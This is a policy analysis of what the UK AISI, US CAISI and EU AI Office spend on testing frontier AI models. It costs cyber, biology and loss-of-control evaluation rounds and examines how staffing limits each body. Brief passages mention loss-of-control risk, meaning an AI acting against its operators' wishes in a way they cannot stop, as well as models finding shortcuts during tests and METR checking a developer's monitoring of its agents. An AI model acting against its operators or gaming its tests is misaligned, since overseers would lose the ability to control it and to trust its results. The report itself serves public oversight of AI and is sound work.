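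Werner (2025), in *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*, reported that the Digital Europe Programme funds the tender and that bids were due by 25 August 2025. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), FAR.AI, a nonprofit AI safety group, will lead the first lot for three years. Its partners are SecureBio and the risk specialists SaferAI, and the consortium has three subcontractors. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor for red-teaming on the manipulation lot.

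The consultancy Technopolis won the sociotechnical lot with partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO. The work began with a meeting in January 2026 and will run until the end of 2028, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026). The Commission's contract award notice should list the lead contractors for the other four lots and the value of each one.

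Little is public about what the contractors have delivered. The winners' announcements, from early February 2026, describe only plans. The new tests will be private to the Commission, so outsiders may never see much of the work, and a lack of publications does not mean it is late. The biology tests should take less time than a completely new set because SecureBio will adapt existing tests, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, and build new ones only to fill gaps.

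If the Commission spends the money evenly over three years and divides it equally among the lots, it will spend about €3m a year, or around €500,000 per lot. At the illustrative staff cost of €100,000 to €200,000 per person a year, that would pay for about two and a half to five people per lot. These contracts therefore add a small specialist team for each risk, which is useful for building tests but may not be enough to examine several new models at once.

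The AI Office's own staff also test models. In July 2025 the Office was one of three members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes that tested agents for a joint exercise on cybersecurity, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The Office's safety unit also does regulatory work, so it can spend only part of its time on testing.

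The low estimate is €2.3m a year, assuming that 8 people in the unit test models, at €100,000 each, and that half of the €3m a year for contractors goes on testing. The high estimate is €7m a year, assuming 20 people at €200,000 each and the full €3m. Twenty is close to the unit's minimum of 21 technical staff. The estimate depends most on how many staff test models and what they cost, because the price of the tender is already public.

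A rise in the Office's headcount would not necessarily mean more testing. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to simplify the AI Act, would have the Office supervise certain AI systems and set up a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out AI products under supervision. It estimated that these new tasks would need 53 full-time posts, 15 of which existing staff could fill. Hiring for the other 38 would increase the Office's staff by about a quarter without adding anyone to test advanced models.

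### Comparing the estimates

| Body | Period | Low | High | Figure that would change the estimate most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | April 2026 to March 2027 | £10.6m | £37.1m | Spending on computing and outside contracts for testing |
| CAISI | October 2025 to September 2026 | $5m | $11m | Share of staff time spent on testing |
| AI Office | 2026 | €2.3m | €7m | Number and cost of safety unit staff who test models |

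AISI probably spends more on testing than either of the others, even if its low estimate and their high estimates are right. At $1.34 to the pound, CAISI's high estimate is a little over £8m, and €7m is less than £7m. For CAISI to be ahead, AISI would have to spend less than about 14% of its £60m on testing. That would be surprising, because that amount wouldn't cover even the low estimate for staff and the two larger contracts over two years.

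The size of AISI's lead is much less certain. AISI could be spending a little more than CAISI on testing or several times as much. The ranges also don't measure the quality of the testing, because a body can spend a lot on a test that developers and ministers learn little from.

### Mistakes that distort the estimate

The most common shortcut is to divide a body's whole budget by the number of models it has tested. For AISI, £66m divided by 30 models gives £2.2m per model, but the budget covers one year and the count covers more than two. Using about 12 models a year raises the figure to £5.5m, which is still misleading because the £66m also pays for grants, research and policy work. Correcting only one of these errors can make the estimate less accurate.

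By the same method, CAISI's $10m divided by 40 evaluations gives $250,000 each, about a twelfth of AISI's £2.2m. But the two counts measure different things, and CAISI's probably covers more than one year, so the gap doesn't show that the US has found a far more efficient way to test models.

Adding up announcements can inflate grants as well as budgets. The Alignment Project's £15m and £27m, for example, are the same fund at different dates. The £27m also includes OpenAI's contribution, so counting all of it as AISI's spending would overstate British public money. Contract totals can be inflated by using the maximum instead of the contract's value. The fund for outside evaluations cost less than half of the top of its advertised range.

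Leaving out what other organisations pay for, by contrast, makes testing look too cheap. Developers run their own tests and prepare the versions of their models that public bodies examine. Staff on loan to CAISI from other agencies don't appear in its budget either. In Britain, DSIT awarded NPL Management Limited, which runs the National Physical Laboratory, a separate four-year contract worth £10.5m for a Centre for AI Measurement (Find Tender, *Centre for AI Measurement*). The centre will help industry check AI products, so it may improve evaluation methods without appearing in an estimate of what AISI spends on testing.

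International exercises can also distort the comparison, because several institutes can count the same test as their own work while each pays for only part of it. Dividing one institute's spending by the number of tests it lists will then underestimate what the tests cost. Future budgets have the same problem, because CAISI would need more money to do the same number of evaluations if another agency took back staff it had lent.

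## Pricing one round of model testing

Adding up the cost of each part of a round gives a better estimate than dividing a body's whole budget by the number of models it has tested. Based on published figures, which cover most of the parts, a quick automated check of one model costs about $60,000 and a deep round before release costs about $1m, plus a share of the cost of tests and experiments that serve several models. In both cases, most of the money pays for staff.

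### Staff time

IFP puts the all-in cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, which is about $29,000 a month. It starts from $195,200, the top salary on the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplies by 1.8 because NIST's internal running costs are about 1.78 times its salary bill. IFP uses the same salary for everyone and acknowledges that this overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior technical staff. A testing team is mostly technical staff, so the figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

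The nearest equivalents for AISI and the AI Office are the costs per staff year assumed earlier, £150,000 to £200,000 and €100,000 to €200,000. If IFP's multiplier held in Europe, salaries would be about £83,000 to £111,000 in London and €56,000 to €111,000 in Brussels. A staff month would cost AISI £12,500 to £16,700 and the AI Office €8,300 to €16,700. At $1.34 to the pound, the British range is 57% to 77% of IFP's figure, so the same round should be noticeably cheaper in London than in Washington.

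The multiplier can be checked against the accounts of METR, a US nonprofit that tests whether AI models could act dangerously on their own. According to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, METR spent $8.23m in 2024, including $4.08m on salaries, or about $2.02 in total for each dollar of pay. IFP's full model, which adds overheads, contracts and computing, comes to $2.33. The two figures are fairly close, and part of the gap may come from the free computing METR gets from AI companies.

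### Building tests and keeping them hard

AISI estimated that a contract to develop its chemistry and biology tests would cost £950,000, or about $1.27m. METR (2026) gives estimated prices for two other sets of biology questions, $0.4m for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9m for LAB-Bench, which covers biology research more widely. Because these prices differ sevenfold, a budget line for a "new biology test" is hard to interpret without a description of the test.

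Outside experts are a small part of the price. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, pays biologists about $50 to $100 an hour to write and review test tasks, and to attempt them to provide a human score for comparison. At the top rate, 1,000 hours would cost $100,000. Weapons specialists, who may need security clearance, probably charge more.

How long a test stays useful matters more. IFP expects tests to run for many years before they need major updates, which would let a body move its engineers to other work after the first wave. METR is less optimistic because models now beat most biology benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks) within months, and a test that every new model passes can no longer help rule out a danger. AISI's experience with hacking tests is closer to METR's view. In early 2026 no model had completed either of AISI's two cyber ranges,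 but by May one model had completed both.

If AISI tests 12 models a year, a £950,000 set of tests costs about £26,000 per model if it lasts three years, £79,000 if it lasts one year, and almost £240,000 if it lasts four months.

### Running the tests

"The Last Ones" is AISI's simulated attack on a company network. A model must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates a human expert would need 14 hours. The model starts inside the network, which has no active monitoring or defensive tools, so a real attack would usually be harder.

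The AI Security Institute (AISI) limits each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Developers charge by the token. Because results vary a lot between attempts, AISI gives most recent models ten attempts. It found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

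Bowley's blog post *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* (2026), which draws on AISI's paper about the range, puts the cost of Opus 4.6's best attempt at about $80. That attempt took around ten hours and reached step 22. At that price, ten attempts would cost about $800. This is cheap for a billion tokens, probably because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step and developers charge much less for text their systems have already processed.

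Mythos costs five times as much per token. The $80 attempt used its full limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI applied the same limit to Mythos, so a Mythos attempt would cost an estimated $400 and ten would cost $4,000. Bowley's higher estimate of $880 per attempt assumes that the harder steps also use more tokens, which the limit would prevent.

Evaluators repeat these runs for each new version of a model as well as for each new model. When the AI Security Institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, the model completed the attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the earlier version. The 95% confidence intervals are 31% to 83% for the newer version and 11% to 60% for the earlier one, so ten attempts each on this range are too few to prove that the newer version is better. It probably is, since it also completed the second range, which no earlier model had done.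 Thirty more attempts on each version would roughly halve the intervals and cost $24,000 in tokens.

AISI also uses smaller hacking challenges. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 71, with five attempts at each and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI wrote with the security company Irregular, reports that an attempt at that limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. All 355 attempts therefore cost about $3,550.

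A lower token limit would save little money and might lead a tester to report that a model cannot do something it can. In AISI's tests, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and going back to 10 million would save less than $3,550 on the whole set. In other subjects, the benefit of a higher limit depends on the test. McFadyen and colleagues found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by about 12 percentage points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, going from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points. Elicitation therefore includes finding out where extra attempts and tokens stop helping, which takes staff time as well as tokens. When Toby Ord asked for METR's cost data, he learned that METR aims to show the best performance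 a model can reach, regardless of cost.

Academic benchmarks for agents cost similar amounts. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $4,400 per model. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of these benchmarks at roughly $800. Some combinations of model and benchmark cost much more. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports a cost of over $2,200 for a single pass through one software benchmark with the most expensive model.

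### Reading the transcripts

A transcript is the full record of what a model did during a run. IFP notes that evaluators must read through hundreds of pages to see whether a model solved a task properly, found a shortcut or failed because the question was faulty. If a tester spent 20 minutes on each transcript, using software to find the important passages, reviewing the 355 attempts at the hacking challenges and ten attempts at "The Last Ones" would take 122 hours, or most of a staff month. At IFP's rate, that would cost about $25,000, almost six times the $4,350 for the tokens.

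AISI had a similar experience when it used AI models to look for security flaws in its own computing environment. It reports that the whole project used less than £1,000 in tokens. In one method, models read source code and reported possible flaws. This method was easy to set up but took the most human time, because experienced engineers had to pick out the important reports.

### Experiments with people

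Automated tests measure what a model knows and can do on a computer. Testing whether the model helps a person requires an uplift study, and the most realistic kind is done in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The tasks modelled the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Participants had no technical help, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group they came from.

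The main measure was whether a participant could complete all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI did (5.2%) and five without (6.6%), so the trial found no significant benefit from AI. But the team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

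The team then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut novices' success by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. A government deciding whether to require stronger safeguards could reasonably want a more precise estimate.

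Narrowing the interval is expensive because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of participants:

standard error = s / √n

Here s measures how much results vary from person to person and n is the number of people. Halving the error requires doubling √n, which takes four times as many people, 612 instead of 153. Because the result is a ratio, the calculation uses a logarithmic scale, where halving and doubling are equally far from no effect. The interval from 0.74 to 2.62 is 1.26 wide on that scale. Halving that width around the same centre gives an interval of about 1.0 to 1.9, which would only just rule out AI making no difference.

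Even 612 people might not be enough. The interval also reflects uncertainty about how much AI's effect differs between tasks, and the trial had only five tasks. Reducing that part of the uncertainty would require more tasks rather than more participants.

The trial cost $1.9m, according to METR, which helped to run it. METR describes most of the costs as fixed, meaning that the same participants can easily be given another AI model to use. Adding participants would raise the cost. Mercor's recruitment advert, *Hands-On Biology Wet Lab Assistant Study*, offered up to $5,000 each. At that rate, 459 more people would add $2.3m in pay alone, bringing the total to $4.2m. If laboratory space, materials and supervision also grew in proportion, the trial would cost $7.6m. The true figure is probably between the two. Pay has not fallen since. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, advertised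 $26.25 an hour plus bonuses for what appears to be a follow-up in summer 2026, or about $4,200 per person before bonuses.

A different measure of success would buy precision more cheaply. For a ratio of two success rates, the variance of the logarithm is roughly:

1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂

Here a and b are the numbers of people who succeeded in each group, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. The standard error is 0.65 for the three core tasks together, where four and five people succeeded, and 0.13 for growing cells alone, where 53 and 42 did. The result for growing cells is five times as precise, with the same people in the same laboratory, and matching that precision for the three tasks together would take about 25 times as many participants. But growing cells is only one step towards making a virus.

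Studies at a desk are far cheaper. Mercor's *STEM Uplift Trials* advertised $40 an hour for 16 hours of writing laboratory protocols, or $640 per participant. But writing a good protocol doesn't show that a participant could carry it out. Models already did very well on written biology tests when Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit in the laboratory.

A laboratory trial also takes too long to fit within one round. METR notes that developers usually leave days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new leading models came out while the trial was running. METR proposes running these trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests used in each round are still a good guide. At $1.9m each, two trials a year would cost $3.8m.

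### A quick check of an open-weight model

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so testing one requires no agreement with its developer. The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, ten attempts each at "The Last Ones". It reported that GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released less than seven months earlier. The costing below adds AISI's smaller challenges and the eight academic benchmarks. It assumes that the body already has all the tests, and the staff months are also assumed.

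| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones" | 10 attempts × $80 | $800 |
| Smaller hacking challenges | 71 tasks × 5 attempts × $10 | $3,550 |
| Eight agent benchmarks | Published median | $800 |
| Setting up the model | Half a staff month | $14,500 |
| Reading 365 transcripts | One staff month | $29,000 |
| Writing and checking the report | Half a staff month | $14,500 |
| **Total** | | **$63,150** |

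Tokens make up 8% of the total cost. Doubling token prices would add about $5,000, while doubling the time spent on transcripts would add $29,000. The token prices are also probably too high, since they come from leading commercial models and open-weight models usually cost less to run. With AISI's lower staff costs, the check would cost about £29,000 to £37,000.

This check is most informative about hacking. Adding an existing set of biology questions would need few tokens, but someone with the right background would have to read the answers.

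### A deep round before release

The second cost estimate covers cyber, biology and loss of control (the risk that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it). It assumes that the model is expensive, with tokens at Mythos's price, and that the developer supplies two versions before release.

| Part of the round | Staff months | Staff cost | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
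| Arranging access, secure setup and planning | 2 | $58,000 | |
| Cyber: elicitation and running tests | 4 | $116,000 | $51,500 |
| Cyber: reading transcripts | 2 | $58,000 | |
| Biology: automated tests and expert marking | 4 | $116,000 | $45,000 |
| Biology: desk-based uplift study | 3 | $87,000 | $128,000 |
| Loss of control: all stages | 6 | $174,000 | $40,000 |
| Report, briefings and work with the developer on fixes | 3 | $87,000 | |
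| **Total** | **24** | **$696,000** | **$264,500** |

The other costs come from these calculations:

- **Cyber:** ten attempts at each of AISI's two ranges at $400 each, plus 355 attempts at the smaller challenges at $50 each, come to $25,750. Testing two versions doubles that. The price of the second range is an assumption.
- **Biology tests:** 400 hours of outside experts at $100 an hour, plus an allowance of $5,000 for tokens.
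- **Uplift study:** 200 participants, the average in AISI's own plans, for 16 hours at $40 an hour.
- **Loss of control:** 100 tasks with eight attempts each at $50 an attempt. Eight is about the number METR uses, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. The number of tasks and the price are assumptions.

The round costs $960,500, of which staff account for 72%. The number of staff months is the least certain part of the estimate. Halving it would lower the cost to about $610,000, and doubling it would raise the cost to about $1.66m. The central estimate assumes two person-years of work. This is a little below the earlier estimate for AISI of two and a half to six per model, as expected, since that estimate includes building the tests. At AISI's staff costs, the same round would cost between £500,000 and £600,000.

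### Costs paid once and costs that recur

The deep round also relies on tests and laboratory trials that are used for other models, so its share of their cost depends on how many rounds use them.

| Cost | When it recurs | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Building tests for three risks | When models outgrow them | $3.8m |
| Laboratory trials | Twice a year | $3.8m a year |
| The deep round itself | With every model | $960,500 |
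| Cyber tokens and reading for one more version | With every version | About $55,000 |

The $3.8m for building tests assumes that each of the three risks needs a set of tests as expensive as AISI's chemistry and biology contract. If the tests last a year and the body does 12 deep rounds, each round costs $1.6m, including about $635,000 for its share of the tests and trials. If the body does only four rounds, each costs $2.9m, even if it works just as efficiently. Several institutes could avoid some of that cost by sharing tests and trials.

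Twelve deep rounds a year would cost about $19m (£14m). That is within the estimated range of £10.6m to £37.1m for AISI's spending on testing, but well above the $11m at the top of CAISI's range. In practice, neither body would test every model so thoroughly.

### Checking the price against METR

METR's output offers a rough test of the loss-of-control costing. *Progress Report September-November 2025* (METR, 2025) lists evaluations of five models in three months, including one of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release. METR also wrote there that each of its three lines of work could use around $5m in 2026. At that pace, 20 models a year, $5m would be about $250,000 per model. The loss-of-control part of the deep round costs $214,000, or about $262,000 including a third of the access and reporting costs.

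The match is closer than the evidence supports. The $5m is a funding target, not spending, and it also covers research, such as a study of how much AI speeds up software developers, so METR's true cost per evaluation is lower. On the other hand, METR's spending doesn't include the "significant free tokens" it gets from AI companies, and some of the five evaluations were much lighter than a deep round.

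METR has since moved some of its effort away from testing one model at a time. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, and one of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the company's monitoring of its own AI agents. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) argues that regular assessments of whole companies are more promising for loss-of-control risks than separate assessments of each model at release. A public body that took this approach would pay for loss-of-control testing per company per year, and only its cyber and biology costs would still rise with every new model.

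## Checking whether skilled staff are the limit

Staff account for about 72% of the cost of a deep round, so extra money produces more testing only if a body can hire people with it. Skilled staff are the limit if the body has funded posts it can't fill or loses good applicants over pay, vetting or delay, while money is the limit if it turns good applicants away because it has no posts for them.

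Suppose a body has money for 20 posts. If 60 applicants meet its standard, it fills all 20 and turns away 40 qualified applicants, so money for more posts would bring more staff. If only 15 meet the standard and six of them refuse an offer, it fills nine posts. Money for more posts would then add nobody, though higher pay might have persuaded some of the six.

None of the three bodies publishes figures like these. A legislator could ask each for the number of funded posts, applicants who met the standard, offers made and offers refused, along with the reasons for refusal and the number of days between the closing date and the first day of work. Until those figures are available, the evidence has to come from job adverts, headcounts at different dates and reports of who has left.

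### Pay and eligibility

| | AI Office | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $55,000 to $120,000 (2025 adverts) | Up to $195,200 on the ordinary federal scale (2025), more by special routes | £65,000 to £145,000, or about $87,000 to $194,000 (August 2026) |
| Contract | One year at first, six at most (2027 posts) | Federal employment or temporary secondment | Direct employment, secondment or consultancy |
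| Nationality | EU citizens only | Generally US citizens | Almost any for technical posts |
| Vetting | Character references and conflict-of-interest rules | Clearance for classified work | Basic checks for everyone, higher clearance for some posts |

The EU pay range comes from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, published in autumn 2025, and the British one from UK AISI's *Expression of Interest*, an advert for researchers. The gap between them is smaller than it looks, because EU staff pay very little tax. At 2026/27 rates, someone on AISI's top salary of £145,000 keeps about £89,000 ($119,000) after income tax and national insurance but before pension contributions, which is close to the top of the EU range.

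AI companies pay far more than any of the three. Technical staff at the leading companies can easily earn more than $1m a year, according to Transformer. That figure is about five times AISI's top rate or the federal ceiling, and eight times the top of the EU range. The gap with nonprofit evaluators is harder to measure. METR's accounts show $4.08m in salaries for 2024 but not how many people received them. That sum would pay 21 people at AISI's top rate, so if METR had fewer than 21 staff, its average salary was higher than AISI's maximum.

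### European Union

The AI Office took at least a year to fill each of its two most important technical posts. The job of leading the safety unit was vacant from June 2024 until December 2025, when it went to an official with two decades' experience of digital policy (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). Applications for lead scientific adviser, who guides the Office's model evaluations, closed in December 2024. Dozens of people had applied, but the post was still empty in May 2025 (Euronews, 2025) and in December 2025. It has since gone to Alessandro Abate, a professor who works on verifying automated systems (University of Oxford, *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*). He had the job by August 2026, so the appointment came between 12 and 20 months after applications closed.

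The Office had dozens of applicants for one post, which suggests that it was slow to choose, although few of them may have met its standard. Transformer's account of the Office's wider hiring also points to slowness. The process takes several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said that some candidates take other jobs while they wait. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said that rigid pay scales make it hard to attract people from private companies. He doubted that any formal rule requires a balance of nationalities, but thought there was an unstated political wish for one.

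Nationality also limits the pool of candidates. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said there are few European AI experts, and many move to the United States for higher pay or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. But EU pay doesn't deter everyone, since the safety unit has recruited well-qualified people from Oxford, Google and AISI.

Headcounts give the best evidence of unfilled posts. In autumn 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. The following spring it had just over 140, according to the reply to Parliament in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. It had grown by about 15 rather than the planned 35. People leaving may explain part of the shortfall, but replacing them doesn't add testing capacity.

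The next increase depends on a call for applications that the Commission opened in July 2026. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) estimates that there will be about 40 contract posts over the course of 2027, all for enforcing the AI Act. Four conditions reduce what that number means for testing:

- The posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget and on its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, and the Commission may adjust, postpone or cancel them.
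- Initial contracts last one year and can be extended to six years in total.
- Applicants must be EU citizens, know two EU languages, and pass a standard test for contract staff before they can start.
- Only one of the four job profiles, technology specialist, includes building and running model evaluations. The others are legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals.

The call doesn't specify how the posts will be divided. If half go to technology specialists, the Office gains 20, some of whom will work on investigations or policy.

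Its timetable could repeat the problem Uuk described. Applications closed on 8 September 2026, and the Commission will search its database of applicants each time a post comes up. Applicants will have waited about four months for a post that comes up in January 2027, and about 15 months for one that comes up in December 2027. By then, the best candidates are likely to have found something else. The six-year limit matters less at first, but it adds to the number of people the Office has to replace. If contract staff stay for three years on average, the Office will need about 13 new people a year to keep 40 posts filled.

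Several proposals go well beyond 40 posts. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued that the safety and compliance units alone should have at least 200 staff. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, cites a report by Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If the starting point is the 40 or so people in the safety unit, reaching 160 would require a net gain of about 30 a year for four years, which is more than the whole Office has recently managed.

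Extra money can still buy outside expertise. The €9m tender lets the Office use organisations such as SecureBio, whose American staff it could not hire as officials. The Office also has a panel of 60 independent experts serving two-year terms (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), and it can appoint them to evaluate models. If each gave ten days a year, the panel would add 600 days, or a little under three person-years. That would be valuable for checking methods and difficult results but would cover little more than one deep round.

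Staffing was probably the limit for the AI Office up to spring 2026, mostly because of the hiring process. The 2027 posts also need money, so a budget cut could stop them. But doubling the number of posts would probably not double the number of new staff unless the Commission also hired faster.

### United States

IFP argues that CAISI must pay its scientists and engineers at least at the top grade of the General Schedule, the ordinary federal pay scale, and its senior researchers and team leads more than the scale allows. It says NIST can do this by creating senior scientific and professional posts (known as ST and SL), which have their own pay scale, or by using the "excepted service", which lets agencies hire outside the usual competitive process. Both routes still offer federal pay, which would not come close to matching an AI company's.

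CAISI can also borrow staff from other federal agencies. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities, state governments and some nonprofits lend it staff for a limited time. Secondments are useful when testing a new model requires a particular specialist, but IFP calls them piecemeal and doesn't think they could staff even its smallest version of the centre. When borrowed staff leave, they also take what they have learned about CAISI's tests with them.

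The centre's problems since 2025 have had at least as much to do with its leadership. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, when staff feared layoffs and NIST had no permanent head, according to Fortune (2025). In April 2026 the administration hired a new director and fired him within days, the Associated Press reported. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, identifies him as Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher. His replacement, Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's science office, resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been the centre's acting head since.

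In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science and cyber advisers, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. If CAISI has about 33 staff, the number its budget would support on IFP's cost model, they make up one in eleven. They might still oversee CAISI's work and might get it more attention and money, but advising the White House would take time they could spend managing evaluations.

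These events probably make recruitment harder in ways that pay can't fix. A researcher thinking of leaving an AI company for CAISI would know that the last person to leave one to lead the centre lasted a few days. They would also know that the centre has stopped publishing its assessments, which matters to scientists who want others to see their work. This is an inference, because nobody has published a survey of people who turned down jobs there.

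The number of people the centre has lost isn't public either. The Associated Press mentions departures but gives no figure. A temporary loan pays for a third of CAISI's budget, and unless Congress or NIST replaces it, the centre will have to lose about 11 people or cut something else. Funding is therefore the limit on keeping the present team. For a much bigger team, the limit could easily be the number of good people willing to join.

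### United Kingdom

AISI pays its technical staff more than ordinary civil servants by adding a "technical talent allowance" to a base salary close to the normal civil service rate. The top salary of £145,000 combines a base of £74,605 with an allowance of £70,395, which almost doubles the base. At the lowest of the five levels, the allowance adds between 63% and 88% to the base. AISI places these posts outside the government's pay framework for digital specialists because it says they require unusually deep knowledge of advanced AI.

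The hiring rules are also looser. UK AISI's *Careers* lists the steps for technical applicants as a CV, a short statement, one or two skills tests and two to four interviews. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for these posts and sponsor their visas. Applicants for other posts need Commonwealth citizenship, settled status or another qualifying link. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, told Transformer that AISI could operate like a start-up inside government because the government had deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy.

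Security vetting limits this freedom somewhat. The two lower levels of national security clearance usually require at least two years of recent UK residence, and the highest usually requires ten. Not every post needs clearance, but AISI strongly prefers people who could pass the first level. A biologist who moves from Boston to London could therefore start work on published tests soon after arriving, but might have to wait two years to work on classified ones, however high the salary.

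AISI grew quickly at first. Less than three months after it opened, its technical staff had more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent not familiar faces*. By August 2025 it had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. In July 2026 DSIT put the technical staff at over 100. Growth slowed from more than 40 technical staff a year before August 2025 to about 11 a year if the true number was close to 100, or about 33 if it was 120.

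With 250 employees, AISI's £60m comes to £240,000 (about $322,000) per person, less than the $454,000 that IFP's model gives for CAISI. The New York Times' "roughly 100 employees" was probably a count of technical staff. Using 250 employees instead of 110, with every other assumption unchanged, lowers the estimate of AISI's yearly spending on testing from £10.6m–£37.1m to £6.4m–£17.5m. AISI's low estimate is then below CAISI's high one, so its lead in testing is likely but no longer certain. Some of the 250 may be cheaper support staff or paid by other departments, which would push the range back up.

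The reason growth slowed matters a great deal for the new £120m. The most likely reason is money, since AISI's allocation fell slightly in April 2026. In June 2026, AISI was still advertising for a Research Engineer on the same pay range as before. In August it invited researchers whose ideas did not fit its current teams to register their interest, and promised to contact them if a suitable post arose. AISI would have less reason to keep a list of good people if it were struggling to find them.

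In late November, a month after AFP reported the extra funding, AISI's careers page listed no technical vacancies, although it advertised for an engineer to look after workplace technology. AISI may have been waiting for its new budget, it may have just filled its posts, or the move to the Cabinet Office may have held up recruitment. The page may also have been out of date, since it still placed AISI in DSIT, which no longer existed. The explanations will be easier to tell apart in 2027. If AISI has its new allocation by then, dozens of advertisements for technical posts would mean money was the limit, and only a few would mean something else is.

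AISI has lost several of its best-known people. Its careers page lists Geoffrey Irving, who came from DeepMind, as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont, former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, had replaced Oliver Ilott as head of the institute. Turnover at the top is normal in a young organisation, and these departures are weak evidence about the rest of the staff. But senior researchers attract other researchers, and they are the hardest to replace on a salary of £145,000.

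### What higher pay would and would not fix

AISI's top rate was £145,000 in August 2026, the same as in a 2025 AISI advert copied on IT Jobs Watch, *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*. The base salary rose by £5,835 and the allowance fell by the same amount. If prices rose by 3% over the year, the top rate fell by about £4,000 in real terms.

Raising pay would be fairly cheap. An extra £30,000 a year for each of 100 technical staff would cost £3m before employer taxes, or 5% of AISI's £60m. Paying it through the allowance would add nothing to the pension bill, because AISI's 28.97% contribution applies only to base salary. The same £3m would pay for 15 to 20 more employees at £150,000 to £200,000 each, all-in, so the rise is worthwhile if it leads at least that many more good people to join or stay. That is unlikely at a body that already has plenty of good applicants, which should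 spend the money on more posts, but a pay rise may be the best use of the money at a body with empty posts.

No realistic pay rise would match AI company salaries. Paying 100 technical staff $1m each would cost about £75m, more than AISI's whole annual budget before the new money. Public bodies have to hire people who will accept less, for instance because they want early access to unreleased models, influence on policy, or research without commercial pressure. AISI advertises all three. A moderate rise would mostly help recruit people who already want the job but have a mortgage to pay, or who are comparing it with one at a university or an ordinary software company.

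The obstacles that pay leaves in place differ between the three:

- In Brussels, the citizenship rule and the slow process would remain. The AI Office can't simply decide to pay more either, because its staff are on Commission-wide pay scales.
- In Washington, a higher salary would not give CAISI a permanent director or let its staff publish.
- In London, the residence requirement for security clearance would still keep new arrivals off some of the work.

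An evaluation body could speed up hiring by spending money on recruiters and administrative staff, which is much cheaper than raising everyone's salary. But if the Commission's delays come from its selection rules, extra recruiters would speed up its hiring only a little.

### The pool at independent evaluators

When a government hires an evaluator who was already testing models at a nonprofit, it doesn't add a tester for the public. Christoph describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess leading models as even thinner than the AI Office's own staff. Paul Christiano, the US institute's first head of AI safety, had founded the nonprofit whose evaluation team became METR. Public bodies also hire from each other. For example, the AI Office hired Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI, and at least two people moved from the AI Office to AISI in 2025.

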